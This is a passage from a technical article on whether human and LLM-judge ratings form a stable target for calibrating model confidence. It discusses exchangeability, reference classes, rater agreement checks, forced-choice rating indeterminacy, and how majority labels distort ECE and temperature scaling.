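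Exchangeability fails most obviously when raters fall into groups. Suppose that 80% of people who put financial prudence first approve of the loan advice, compared with 20% of people who put family loyalty first. An evaluator hires two raters from the first group on Monday and two from the second on Tuesday. The probability of "approve, approve, reject, reject" is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41. The probability of "reject, reject, approve, approve" is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016. Exchangeable beliefs would give these sequences the same probability, since both contain two approvals, but the first is 256 times as likely as the second. De Finetti's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the evaluator's beliefs.

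She could restore exchangeability by drawing raters at random from an equal mixture of both kinds and ignoring which kind each one is. The limit would then be 0.5, which is wrong for every rater. If she knows a rater's kind, she should use 0.8 or 0.2. Raters may still be exchangeable within each kind, but she would then have two targets for one answer.

Strict and lenient raters cause a similar difficulty. Dawid asks for the probability that a student, Karl, will fail his statistics exam. One reasonable estimate is how often Karl fails his other exams, and another is how often other students fail statistics. The two will usually differ. A target correctness distribution corresponds to the second estimate, with raters in place of students and the answer in place of the exam. It uses other raters' grades for the same answer and ignores how strict or lenient the next rater is. One can in principle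 combine both kinds of information, but Dawid calls this "highly non-trivial to implement".

Even when the limit exists, it may not have been a property of the answer from the start. Dawid describes an urn with one red and one green ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. The draws are exchangeable and the share of red balls settles down to a limit, but that limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws largely determine it. Something similar can happen on a website where visitors see earlier votes and tend to follow them. Two copies of the same answer could end up with 20% and 90% approval because their early votes happened to differ. A single sequence of votes can't show whether this has happened. To find out, the evaluator would have to start again with new raters who can't see the old votes.

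### No true distribution, only constructions

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, reject, for predictions about people, the usual machine-learning description of data as samples from a true probability distribution that a good model should approximate. They think no such distribution exists, and that people construct probabilities rather than discover them.

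They first consider what the true distribution could be. The best candidate is the set of frequencies in a whole population, such as everyone in the United States over the next 10 or 20 years. But these frequencies depend on the period chosen, especially for people with unusual characteristics, and nothing in the world determines which period is right. Such frequencies can also be useless. Suppose only three people in a population of millions share a profile that includes a very high income, and two of them happened to default on a loan. A sensible lender would rely on the general pattern that people with high incomes tend to repay, rather than treat 2/3 as the probability of default for that profile.

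They illustrate the role of such choices with census data from the four largest US states. They trained pairs of models to predict income, one on data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017, and compared each pair's predictions for people in the 2018 data. For well-tuned models, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%, yet accuracy hardly changed, so it gives almost no guidance on which prediction to prefer.

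This result doesn't prove there is no true distribution. Someone who believes in one can reply that it drifted between 2014 and 2017, or that both models estimated it imperfectly, one of them from much less data. The argument about unusual profiles is better evidence for their view. But an evaluator faces the practical problem either way, because the choice of population changes individual probabilities and she can't use the usual measure of performance to determine which are right.

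Their alternative is to work with finite populations and count. An urn holds every case of interest, and someone draws a sample from it without replacement. If the cases are the ten counsellors, seven of whom approve, there are 252 ways to choose five of them. In 210 of these, three or four of the five approve, a share of 0.6 or 0.8, which is as close to 0.7 as a sample of five can get. Counting alone therefore shows that 83% of the possible samples are about as representative as they can be.

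Höltgen and Williamson prove a more general result of this kind for machine learning. For nearly all ways of drawing a large enough training set, a model's error rate on that set is close to its error rate on the remaining cases. To conclude that her own sample is probably representative, an evaluator must also assume that every sample was equally likely. She can justify that assumption if she chooses raters at random, but not if she takes whoever is available.

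For grading, this leads back to the share of a named group. Höltgen and Williamson's argument is a reason to stop there rather than treat the panel as a rough estimate of some deeper distribution.

They accept, however, that true distributions are a useful idealisation for gambling devices, and they suggest in a footnote that many languages may be stable enough for the assumption to be harmless. Grading is a mixed case, because the answer is a piece of language but the grade is a person's judgement of it. Whether the assumption is harmless in grading probably depends on the answer. Any competent panel using almost any rubric will fail "the capital of France is Lyon", so it does no harm to speak of that answer's true grade, but the grade for the loan advice could change with the panel or the rubric.

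### The reference class problem for one answer

Suppose an insurer wants the probability that Alice will die in the next 12 months. The usual method is to use the death rate of a group of people like her. But Alice belongs to many groups, such as women, smokers and people who cycle to work, and each has its own rate. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses this example to explain what philosophers, including Alan Hájek, call the reference class problem. Doctors face it in practice. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members.

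A hundred people can grade the same answer, so an evaluator can measure how often they mark it correct. Alice's chance of dying within the year can't be measured this way, because she will either die or not, and nobody can repeat the year. But the evaluator still faces the reference class problem when deciding which gradings to count.

Replacing the financial counsellors with family therapists might lower the share who approve of the loan advice from 0.7 to 0.4. Asking the counsellors whether the advice would help the man who asked, instead of whether it is financially sound, could also change the result. So could the date, since raters may rate advice against lending more favourably after interest rates rise. Changing the scale has a more drastic effect. If raters can only pass or fail the answer, the probability of a 0.8 score drops to zero regardless of the advice.

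None of these "true" probabilities is more correct than the others, so the evaluator has to choose one. Some are more relevant to a particular user, which is a good reason for choosing them.

Being more specific is unlikely to solve the evaluator's problem. Dawid considers whether the risk of death for a man called Sam would settle to a stable value as doctors took more facts about him into account. He sees little evidence that it would, and evidence would be hard to get, because each added fact leaves fewer people who match Sam, until only Sam is left. Similarly, if the evaluator specifies the raters' profession, age, mood and time of day, she eventually has one rater on one occasion, and the share who approve is either 0 or 1.

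Dawid says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!" But he thinks people can still use the concept of individual risk if they explain what they mean by it and what information it takes into account.

### Calibration without a distribution for each answer

The usual kind of calibration doesn't need true probabilities, so much of this matters less than it seems. Dawid suggests starting with the forecasts and comparing them with what happens, and notes that "no commitment as to the existence of 'true probabilities' is called for".

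The same approach works for grades. The evaluator states a procedure that produces one outcome per answer, such as drawing a counsellor at random for each answer and recording whether that person approves. She can then calculate the ECE or the Brier score as usual, even if she thinks the idea of an answer's true distribution is meaningless.

Matching the model's confidence to each answer's own distribution is a much stronger requirement, because every answer must then have one. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states a 0.7 probability of approval for each. The table shows three ways a large panel might judge them.

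| How the panel would judge the answers | Approvals expected from one rater per answer | Average total variation distance | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% approve of every answer | 70 | 0 | 58% |
| Everyone approves of 40, and half approve of each of the other 60 | 70 | 0.24 | 70% |
| Everyone approves of 70, and nobody approves of the other 30 | 70 | 0.42 | 100% |

The model is calibrated in all three cases, but its confidence matches the individual answers only in the first. With one rater per answer, the evaluator can't tell these cases apart. A second rater for each answer would help, because the rate of agreement between raters differs across the cases.

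She can also make the calibration test harder. Dawid describes a series of stricter versions, which check calibration within subsets of the cases. The tester can choose the subsets using any information the forecaster had, but not the outcomes. Suppose the 30 answers nobody approves of are all about family matters. The model assigns those answers a probability of 0.7, but their approval rate is zero, so it fails the test despite being calibrated overall.

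Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test on every subset that information can define, their probabilities must converge as the number of cases grows. Group frequencies alone then nearly determine the individual probabilities, so we need not assume that true ones exist.

The result holds only in the limit of infinitely many cases, so a forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of answers and still pass. The probabilities also depend on the information allowed, and no general method guarantees forecasts that will pass.

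The kind of calibration an evaluator needs depends on how people will use its confidence scores. A company that uses them to decide which of 50,000 draft replies a person should check can manage with calibration over the dataset. But if the man with the brother sees 0.7 next to the advice and takes it to mean that seven in ten counsellors would agree with it, he is relying on a distribution for that one answer.

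### A stable distribution can measure the wrong thing

Even a target that exists and stays the same from one grading to the next may not measure correctness. For example, a judge model might give a 5 to any answer of more than 300 words and a 2 to all others. Every answer would then have a target distribution with all the probability on one grade, and a model could match it perfectly by counting the words in its answer. The model's confidence would be well calibrated but would not indicate whether its answers were any good.

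Real judges have milder forms of this problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour longer outputs when it grades. They present their framework's ability to work with any evaluator as an advantage, because users can replace GPT-4 when a better one is available. But the same calculations also run with a bad evaluator, and a low calibration error can't show whether the judge was rewarding length.

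Psychologists treat this as a question of validity. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017), in *Validity and Truth*, define a test as valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that scores on the test measure that attribute. They add that the meaning of "measures" depends on the theory of measurement used. Under their definition, a test that gives the same scores when repeated isn't necessarily valid.

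Agreement between people isn't enough either. All ten counsellors might approve of the loan advice because it sounds confident, but raters who disagree may all be responding to real features of the advice and weighting them differently. So a wide distribution isn't necessarily less valid than a narrow one.

An evaluator can get some evidence about validity by changing one thing in an answer at a time. She could pad the answer with repetition and see whether its grades go up, or insert a factual error and see whether they go down. If padding raises the grades and errors don't lower them, she shouldn't call the target correctness, however stable it is.

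### What an evaluator has to name

The phrase "the target" doesn't refer to anything until an evaluator has named at least the following:

- The exact question and answer that the raters see, and any reference answer or other material that comes with them.
- The raters, either as a list of people or as a specific version and setup of a judge model, and the rule for choosing which of them grades an answer.
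- The instructions and the scale. If the confidence number is about a single event, such as a grade of at least 4, she has to name that too.
- The date or period of the grading, whether raters can see each other's grades, and whether the distribution counts people or repeated gradings.

For the loan advice, the target might be the share of ten named counsellors who would rate it at least 4 out of 5 on a first reading, working alone in October 2026 with a particular rubric. A stated confidence of 0.7 matches that target if seven of the ten would. The share of ten family therapists is a different target, and a model that is well calibrated for the counsellors could be badly wrong about the therapists.

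## Checking whether ratings form a stable target

An evaluator who has specified her raters, instructions, scale and date still needs to check whether the ratings are stable. Five checks help: using several raters per answer, having the same raters grade again, rewording the instructions, using a second panel, and comparing subgroups. Each check changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so she can tell what caused any change in the grades.

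### Several raters per answer

Suppose 70% of a large population of counsellors would approve of the advice against lending money to a brother. An evaluator asks n of them, chosen at random. The standard error, which is roughly how far her result will typically fall from 70%, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n).

| Raters | Standard error, in percentage points | Average gap between two panels of this size |
|---|---|---|
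| 3 | 26 | 28 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5 |

The last column assumes that both panels come from the same population, so the gap is due to chance alone.

Three raters, the number Huang and colleagues used to check GPT-4's grades, are too few to give a good estimate of the share of raters who would approve an answer. If the true share is 70%, all three will approve the advice 34% of the time, which would suggest that everyone agrees, and a majority will reject it 22% of the time. The evaluator would need about 320 raters to get within 5 percentage points of the true share in 95% of samples. Few projects can afford that for every answer, so it probably makes sense to have a large panel rate a small random selection of answers and use fewer raters for the rest.

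An average approval rate over many answers is much easier to estimate than the rate for a single answer. If a different set of three counsellors grades each of 500 answers, and 70% of the population would approve of each answer, the average approval rate has a standard error of 1.2 points. But if the same three people grade all 500, their strictness affects every rating, and adding more answers won't remove the resulting error.

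Evaluators usually summarise such ratings with an agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, explain why the correction matters. If two raters each use one of two labels 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by luck (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. The simplest correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

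which gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic they prefer, works on the same principle but can also count a one-point disagreement as smaller than a three-point one. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good agreement.

However, a target can be stable even when raters often disagree. Suppose 70% of a large panel approves of each answer. Two raters then agree 58% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance, so the corrected agreement is 0. Yet the target is stable, because another large panel from the same population would find 70% again. Low agreement shows that the answers have no single settled grade, but they may still have a settled distribution of grades.

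Agreement between human raters often falls well below 0.8. SummEval is a set of 1,700 machine-written news summaries that five crowd workers and three experts rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier report a chance-corrected agreement (a kappa coefficient) of 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round. The experts reached 0.71 in a second round. They may have come to understand the criteria in the same way, or they may have moved towards each other's scores. Having new experts rate the summaries alone, with the same instructions, would show which explanation is right.

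Huang and colleagues found that how much raters agree depends on the task. Agreement on summaries is a poor guide to agreement on creative writing, because a rater can check a summary against the article but has nothing comparable for a short story. An evaluator making claims about stories should therefore measure agreement on stories. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey in which only 18% of 135 papers included any analysis of agreement.

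### Regrading by the same raters

If 70% of counsellors approve of the loan advice, the other 30% might be firmly against it, or every counsellor might be wavering. Asking the same counsellors again distinguishes these cases.

| What the counsellors are like | Approval each time | Raters who repeat their own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 70% always approve, 30% never do | 70% | 100% |
| 60% always approve, 20% never do, 20% approve half the time | 70% | 90% |
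| Each approves with probability 0.7 every time | 70% | 58% |

Two different counsellors agree 58% of the time in all three cases, so collecting one grading from each counsellor can't distinguish the cases, however many counsellors take part. If counsellors repeat their own verdicts much more often than they match each other's, the disagreement is between people, and "seven in ten counsellors would approve" is a reasonable description. If they agree with themselves no more often than with each other, the evaluator should describe the target as a share of gradings instead.

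A large panel's approval rate might also fall from 70% to 50% between the two occasions, which random wavering wouldn't cause. The target would then depend on the date, how tired the raters were, or what they had read in between.

People remember their earlier grades, so the evaluator should wait some weeks before having the same answers graded again, and mix them with new ones. Researchers in essay grading and clinical diagnosis routinely report how consistent raters are with themselves, but Haldar and Hockenmaier say that existing benchmarks for generated text don't report this for their human ratings at all. This is a serious gap because researchers who treat human ratings as the standard for a judge model usually can't say how well people would match their own ratings.

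### Reworded instructions

The evaluator keeps the answers fixed and rewords the instructions, intending to keep the criterion the same. Half the counsellors might read "Is this good advice?" and the other half "Would you endorse this advice?" With 100 counsellors assigned at random to each wording and approval near 70%, the difference between the two approval rates has a standard error of 6.5 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points on a chosen answer.

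It also matters whether approval changes by the same amount for every answer. If the new wording lowers approval of every answer by 15 points, raters still rank the answers in the same order, but a confidence of 0.7 that was right under the old wording is now 15 points too high. If approval rises for some answers and falls for others, the two wordings have probably led raters to judge different things, so the evaluator has two targets.

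Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, use a similar design to test models' confidence scores on short factual questions. They hold the answer constant, vary the prompt, and measure how much the confidence changes. Most of the methods they tested were steady under rewording but bad at telling apart answers with different meanings.

In one of their simulations, they generated 100,000 questions with ten answers each and gave every answer a confidence based only on how hard its question was. The ECE was 0.01, even though this method ignored the answers. A panel that gave every answer to a question the same grade would also pass any test of stability. The evaluator therefore still needs to test validity, for example by inserting a factual error.

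### A second panel

The most direct test is to recruit new raters by the same rule, give them the same instructions, and keep them from seeing the old grades. If the target belongs to a population of raters, a new sample from that population should give a similar target.

The two panels will never match exactly. The evaluator can find out how much mismatch to expect by randomly splitting her original panel in half many times and averaging the gap between the halves. Suppose she has 40 raters in each panel and 200 answers. If random halves of one panel differ by 12 points on average, as expected from the table for groups of 20 at 70% approval, then groups of 20 from different panels should also differ by about 12 points. If they differ by 25, something about recruitment has changed the target. Perhaps the first panel came from one firm, or its raters signed up during a week when family debts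 were in the news.

Using many answers makes the comparison more sensitive. Twenty raters give only a rough estimate of one answer's approval rate, but an average gap of 25 points over 200 answers is hard to explain by chance if the expected gap from chance alone is 12. The comparison can still mislead if the same 20 people grade everything, because a few unusually strict raters can shift every answer's approval rate in the same direction.

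A small gap between two panels' ratings is evidence of stability only if the panels were large enough to reveal a big one. Two panels of three from the same population will differ by at least two votes 17% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" between two such panels on a handful of answers is therefore almost no evidence that ratings are stable.

### A comparison of subgroups

A second panel can reproduce the first panel's overall approval rate even when groups of raters disagree, but the rate is stable only while the mix of groups stays the same. Suppose 80% of prudence-minded raters and 20% of loyalty-minded raters approve of the loan advice. A large panel with four prudence-minded raters for every loyalty-minded one will find about 68% approval, while one with the reverse mix will find about 32%.

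The evaluator looks for splits by comparing the groups' ratings of each answer. Comparing only their average grades can miss a real difference, because prudent raters may be kinder to one answer and harsher on another, which can cancel out in the average. With ten people in each group, a gap of 60 points is more than three times its standard error of 18 points. A gap between 75% and 65% is much harder to detect, because its standard error is 9 points even with 50 people in each group. To detect it, the evaluator would need more raters or a consistent pattern over many answers.

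She should also choose the groups before looking at the ratings. If she tries 20 ways of dividing a panel whose members don't differ, a test at the conventional 5% level will flag about one of the divisions by chance.

If the difference between groups is large and repeatable, there are two targets rather than none, and the remedy is to report the groups separately or decide which one matters.

### When a rater finds two answers reasonable

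Even if all five checks come out well, the approval rate can still be partly an artefact of the form. Suppose a rater thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable verdicts on the loan advice, but the form allows only one answer. Her answer then depends on how she breaks the tie as well as on what she thinks of the advice.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study this problem. Forced choice is their term for a task in which the rater must pick a single option. A response set is every option that the rater considers reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out a model of how opinions turn into recorded ratings:

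O = F(Eθ*).

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- θ* (theta star) is the share of raters who hold each response set when they do the task carefully. For a yes-or-no question the possible sets are "yes" only, "no" only, and both.
- E describes rater error. It gives the probability that someone whose careful response set is one thing will report another, for example because she overlooks an option. Multiplying θ* by E gives the response sets that raters would actually report.
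- F describes forced choice. It gives the probability that someone with a particular response set will pick each option when she may pick only one.
- O is the share of raters who pick each option, and it is usually all that a dataset records.

If nobody makes errors, E changes nothing. Suppose 30% of raters find only "yes" reasonable, 20% find only "no" reasonable, and 50% find both reasonable. The recorded result depends on which answer the last group tends to choose.

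| Response set | Share of raters | "Yes" votes if ties go to "yes" 80% of the time | "Yes" votes if ties go to "yes" 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| "No" only | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The majority flips between the two columns, even though the opinions are the same. Depending on how people break ties, the "yes" share could be anything from 30% to 80%. The instruction "approve unless you see a clear problem" could plausibly push it towards 80%, and "approve only if you are sure" towards 30%.

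Errors can shift the "yes" share further. If a fifth of the people who find both verdicts reasonable overlook "no", the reported sets become 40% "yes" only, 20% "no" only and 40% both. The "yes" share rises from 70% to 72% when ties lean towards "yes", and from 40% to 48% when they lean towards "no".

A model that states 0.7 would look perfectly calibrated under one way of breaking ties and 30 points overconfident under the other. A second panel that broke ties the same way as the first would also arrive at 70%, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

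Forced choices alone also don't determine the distribution of response sets. A "yes" share of 70% could come from the opinions in the table, or from a population in which 70% find only "yes" reasonable and the other 30% find only "no" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced-choice data whenever a task has more possible response sets than options.

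A small extra study can recover much of the information lost when raters must choose one verdict. The evaluator asks some raters both for a single verdict and for every verdict they find reasonable, then calculates what fraction of those who picked "no" also found "yes" reasonable. Of every 100 raters in the table, 30 pick "no" when ties lean towards "yes", and 10 of those 30 (one third) also find "yes" reasonable. When ties lean towards "no", 60 pick "no", and 40 of those 60 (two thirds) do. Adding these raters to those who picked "yes" gives 70% + 10% = 80% in the first case and 40% + 40% = 80% in the second, which is the correct share of raters who find "yes" reasonable.

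The better remedy is to write a task that leaves no ties. The evaluator can add a "both are reasonable" option, which would produce the 30%, 20% and 50% directly, or tell raters which answer to give when they are torn. If the rule were that ties go to "no", 30% would answer "yes". That figure is lower than before, but it is clearly the share of raters who think that only approval is reasonable.

The model assumes that, for a given item, all raters with the same response set break ties with the same probabilities, and that all are equally prone to error. Real raters surely vary in both. The model also covers only scales with separate options. A scale from 0 to 5 qualifies, but it has 63 possible response sets, so estimating the share of raters who hold each one would take a very large panel. It would usually be easier to ask raters whether a grade of 4 or more is reasonable, and whether a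 lower grade is.

### The cost of choosing a judge model by forced choice

Researchers usually pick a judge model by checking how often its verdict matches the one most people chose. Guerdan and colleagues tested the drawbacks of this method with nine commercial language models as candidate judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency.

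The researchers compared the judges on two practical tasks. In content filtering, a judge should block the same outputs as people would. In prevalence estimation, its estimate of how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are toxic, should match people's estimate. They picked the judge with the best agreement score and then measured how well it did these tasks. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets.

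In the earlier version, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo as the best judge of whether summaries were fluent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure ranked the wrong judge first even when the researchers assumed that people never found both options reasonable, because the judge models sometimes rated both as reasonable. When a judge model picked the negative option for fluency, the chance that it also rated the positive one as reasonable ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

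The main weakness of the experiments is that the human response sets are simulated. The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They tried several rates, based on those they had measured in the judge models. The 31% is also the worst case. So the study shows that the usual method can choose a poor judge under plausible assumptions about people, but not how often it does so in practice.

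The proposed fix needs fairly little data. A version that estimated the link between forced choices and response sets from only 100 paired ratings did almost as well as one given the exact link. When even that many paired ratings can't be collected, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distributions of forced choices instead of the top verdicts. In their simulations, this worked nearly as well as using response sets until about 20% to 30% of the people who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one.

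### How consistent judge models are

Regrading is much easier to test with judge models than with people. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, with moderate randomness. For the most consistent models, 70% to 80% of ratings matched the model's most frequent score for that response, but for some the figure was only 40% to 50%.

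If anything, this count overstates the judges' consistency, because each rating helps determine the most frequent score it is compared with. But it gives a change from 4 to 5 the same weight as a change from 1 to 5.

The judges also bunched their scores near the top of the scale. Some averaged 7 to 8 out of 10 even on responses the dataset marked as the worse of a pair. On the five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses in a pair the same score about 42% of the time, and InternLM2.5 did so 69% of the time. When most scores are 4s and 5s, a one-point variation in a judge's score can hide most of the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one.

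Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judge models three times each with the same prompts and settings. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself on two tasks: deciding whether a summary is consistent with its article (SummaC) and choosing the better of two chatbot conversations (MT-bench). The last three columns compare the judges' SummaC verdicts with human labels using balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

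| Judge | Self-agreement, SummaC (alpha) | Self-agreement, MT-bench (alpha) | Match with people, one run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judges reached 0.8 on either task, and all were less consistent when comparing conversations. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of MT-bench cases. On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly reliable when rating coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unreliable when rating fluency.

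Switching off the judge's randomness is a poor solution because it makes self-agreement perfect by construction without improving the match with human labels (last column). Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it makes performance worse. That conclusion seems too strong, since the drop from a single random run is under one percentage point and within the normal variation between runs. But switching off the randomness is clearly worse than taking a majority of three random runs, so the variation contains some useful information that a single fixed verdict discards.

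Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025 that are now well behind the best available. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that newer models were more consistent, so current judges may well be more consistent too. Even so, *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) points out that using judge models without trusted scores for comparison accounts for sampling variability but ignores uncertainty about the judge's quality. To draw conclusions about people, an evaluator still has to compare the judge with a human panel, and that panel has to pass the checks too.

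### When to say that no usable target was found

Whether a target is usable depends on how much error its users can tolerate, so the evaluator should set a tolerance before seeing the ratings. If an app will tell people that "about seven in ten counsellors would agree", an error of 10 percentage points is probably acceptable and one of 30 is not.

A usable target can exist even when agreement between raters is low, since a stable 70–30 split produces plenty of disagreement. It can also exist when a small panel splits its vote, or when subgroups differ but each group's grades are stable. If the spread in ratings disappears when raters may choose "both are reasonable", that suggests a fault in the rating form, and the evaluator should fix it and collect ratings again.

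Her case is much stronger if she recruits a new panel by the same rule, or rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, and the shares move by more than both her tolerance and what chance would explain. It also helps her case if a large panel grades the same answers again and its overall verdict changes a lot. She should also have tried the obvious fixes, such as a clearer rubric, a rule for ties, and separate results for groups that differ.

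Even then, the conclusion applies only to what she tried. She might report that, for 200 answers to questions about family money, two panels of 100 counsellors differed by 22 points on average, where chance would produce about 5, and that a revised rubric didn't reduce the gap. That would be a good reason not to claim that a model's confidence matches the share of counsellors who would approve of each answer. Another group of raters or a better question might still supply a stable target.

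## Scoring against the majority verdict or against the spread of judgements

Even when raters split in a stable way, the makers of most test sets collect a few verdicts on each item and keep only the majority verdict. If an evaluator measures calibration against this label, a model that correctly predicts how raters split will look miscalibrated.

Suppose 70% of counsellors would approve of each of ten pieces of advice, and a forecaster states a 0.7 probability of approval every time. Her forecasts match the counsellors' approval rate exactly. But if she is scored against the majority verdict, which is "approve" for all ten, she is right every time with a confidence of 0.7, so her ECE is 0.3. She could reduce her ECE to zero by stating 1.0 every time, but that would hide the three in ten counsellors who reject each piece of advice.

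### A perfect forecaster with a poor score

Baan and colleagues gave the first full account of this problem in 2022. Their starting requirement, which seems hard to reject, is that a forecaster who knows and states what share of raters would choose each label should count as perfectly calibrated. ECE against majority labels violates this requirement wherever raters disagree. The forecaster's top choice always matches the majority, so her accuracy is 100%, and her ECE equals the average share of raters who didn't choose the majority label.

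They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of English sentence pairs with 100 votes each. Raters read a context and a statement, then decided whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. For the context "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the statement "The woman is sewing", 35 raters chose correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither, so the majority label is "correct" by one vote.

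The model was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which they trained to give a probability to each of the three labels. They also tried temperature scaling, the standard repair for an overconfident classifier, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. It divides the model's raw score z for each label by a single number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

probability of label c = exp(z_c ÷ T) ÷ sum over all labels k of exp(z_k ÷ T).

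A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. If a model gives two labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.81 and 0.19. The labels stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

In place of ECE, Baan and colleagues compare the model's probabilities f with the raters' shares π on each item, using three measures:

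- **Human entropy calibration error** is H(f) − H(π). H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c. A negative error means the model is less divided than the raters. The measure ignores which label has which share, so a model that says 30–70 when raters split 70–30 has an error of zero.
- **Human ranking calibration score** records whether the model puts all the labels in the same order as the raters do, and averages this over the items. It ignores the size of the shares, so 40–35–25 counts as a match for 70–20–10.
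- **Human distribution calibration error** is the total variation distance between f and π. It is the strictest of the three, because it is zero only when every probability matches.

The perfect forecaster in their experiment simply repeats the shares of the 100 votes.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
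| ECE against majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the model's ECE, and the perfect forecaster had a higher ECE than the unscaled model. But scaling only reduced the average distance from the raters' judgements from 0.26 to 0.22. It removed some very bad predictions but also made some nearly exact ones less accurate.

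Two features of the experiment make the contrast larger than usual. Baan and colleagues deliberately chose the temperature on the test items to show a best case, so 0.03 is optimistic. ChaosNLI also includes only pairs on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed, which raises the perfect forecaster's ECE. That ECE would be 0.02 on a dataset where only 2% of raters dissent, and hardly anyone would notice the problem.

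Scaling also moved RoBERTa's average entropy error from −0.26 to 0.12, so its predictions went from less spread out than the raters' judgements to more spread out, on average. Baan and colleagues treat this as overshooting, but it isn't clearly a fault. Suppose that, given the information a model has, it is equally likely that 90% of raters would say yes to an item or that 90% would say no. The model's best forecast is 50–50, even though the raters mostly agree. A model with incomplete information will often have to make predictions that are more spread out than the raters' judgements, and the entropy error doesn't distinguish this from needless vagueness.

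### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

Developers also use majority labels to choose the temperature. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, argue that this biases the result towards overconfidence.

The usual method picks the temperature that minimises the average log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. Suppose 70% of counsellors approve of a piece of advice and 30% do not, and the recorded label is "approve". The log score is 0.36 if the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.7, 0.11 at 0.9, and 0.01 at 0.99, so fitting on this item always favours more certainty in "approve". If the developer scored the model on the counsellors' individual votes instead, the average log score would be lowest at 0.7. With majority labels, contested items lower the fitted temperature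 whenever the model picks the majority label, and only items it gets wrong raise it.

The proof assumes that the model picks the majority label on every contested item. Real models sometimes pick another label (RoBERTa chose the majority label on 74% of the ChaosNLI items), and these mistakes offset some of the bias. But the bias persisted in all the experiments. For one image classifier, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full distribution of votes.

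Tao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with synthetic points in three clusters. Simulated raters agree on every point in two of the clusters but split 70–30 on points in the middle one. A small neural network was trained on the majority labels, and temperature scaling then chose a temperature of 0.62, which made the network more confident. ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%. When they instead drew one rater's label at random for each point and averaged the ECE over 100 such draws, it rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. If the clusters are equally large, a network that was certain of the majority label for every point would have an ECE of 10% by this second measure (30% of a third of the points), so scaling had made the network nearly certain even where raters disagreed.

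Tao and colleagues then tested eight models, two on each of four benchmarks. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 tiny photographs, and ChaosNLI has 3,113 sentence pairs. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin conditions, and the researchers had to simulate the dermatologists. For instance, 14% of the simulated dermatologists label an image "mole" when its consensus diagnosis is melanoma, whatever the image looks like. The results on these two benchmarks show that the method can recover simulated disagreement, which is weaker evidence than recovering real disagreement.

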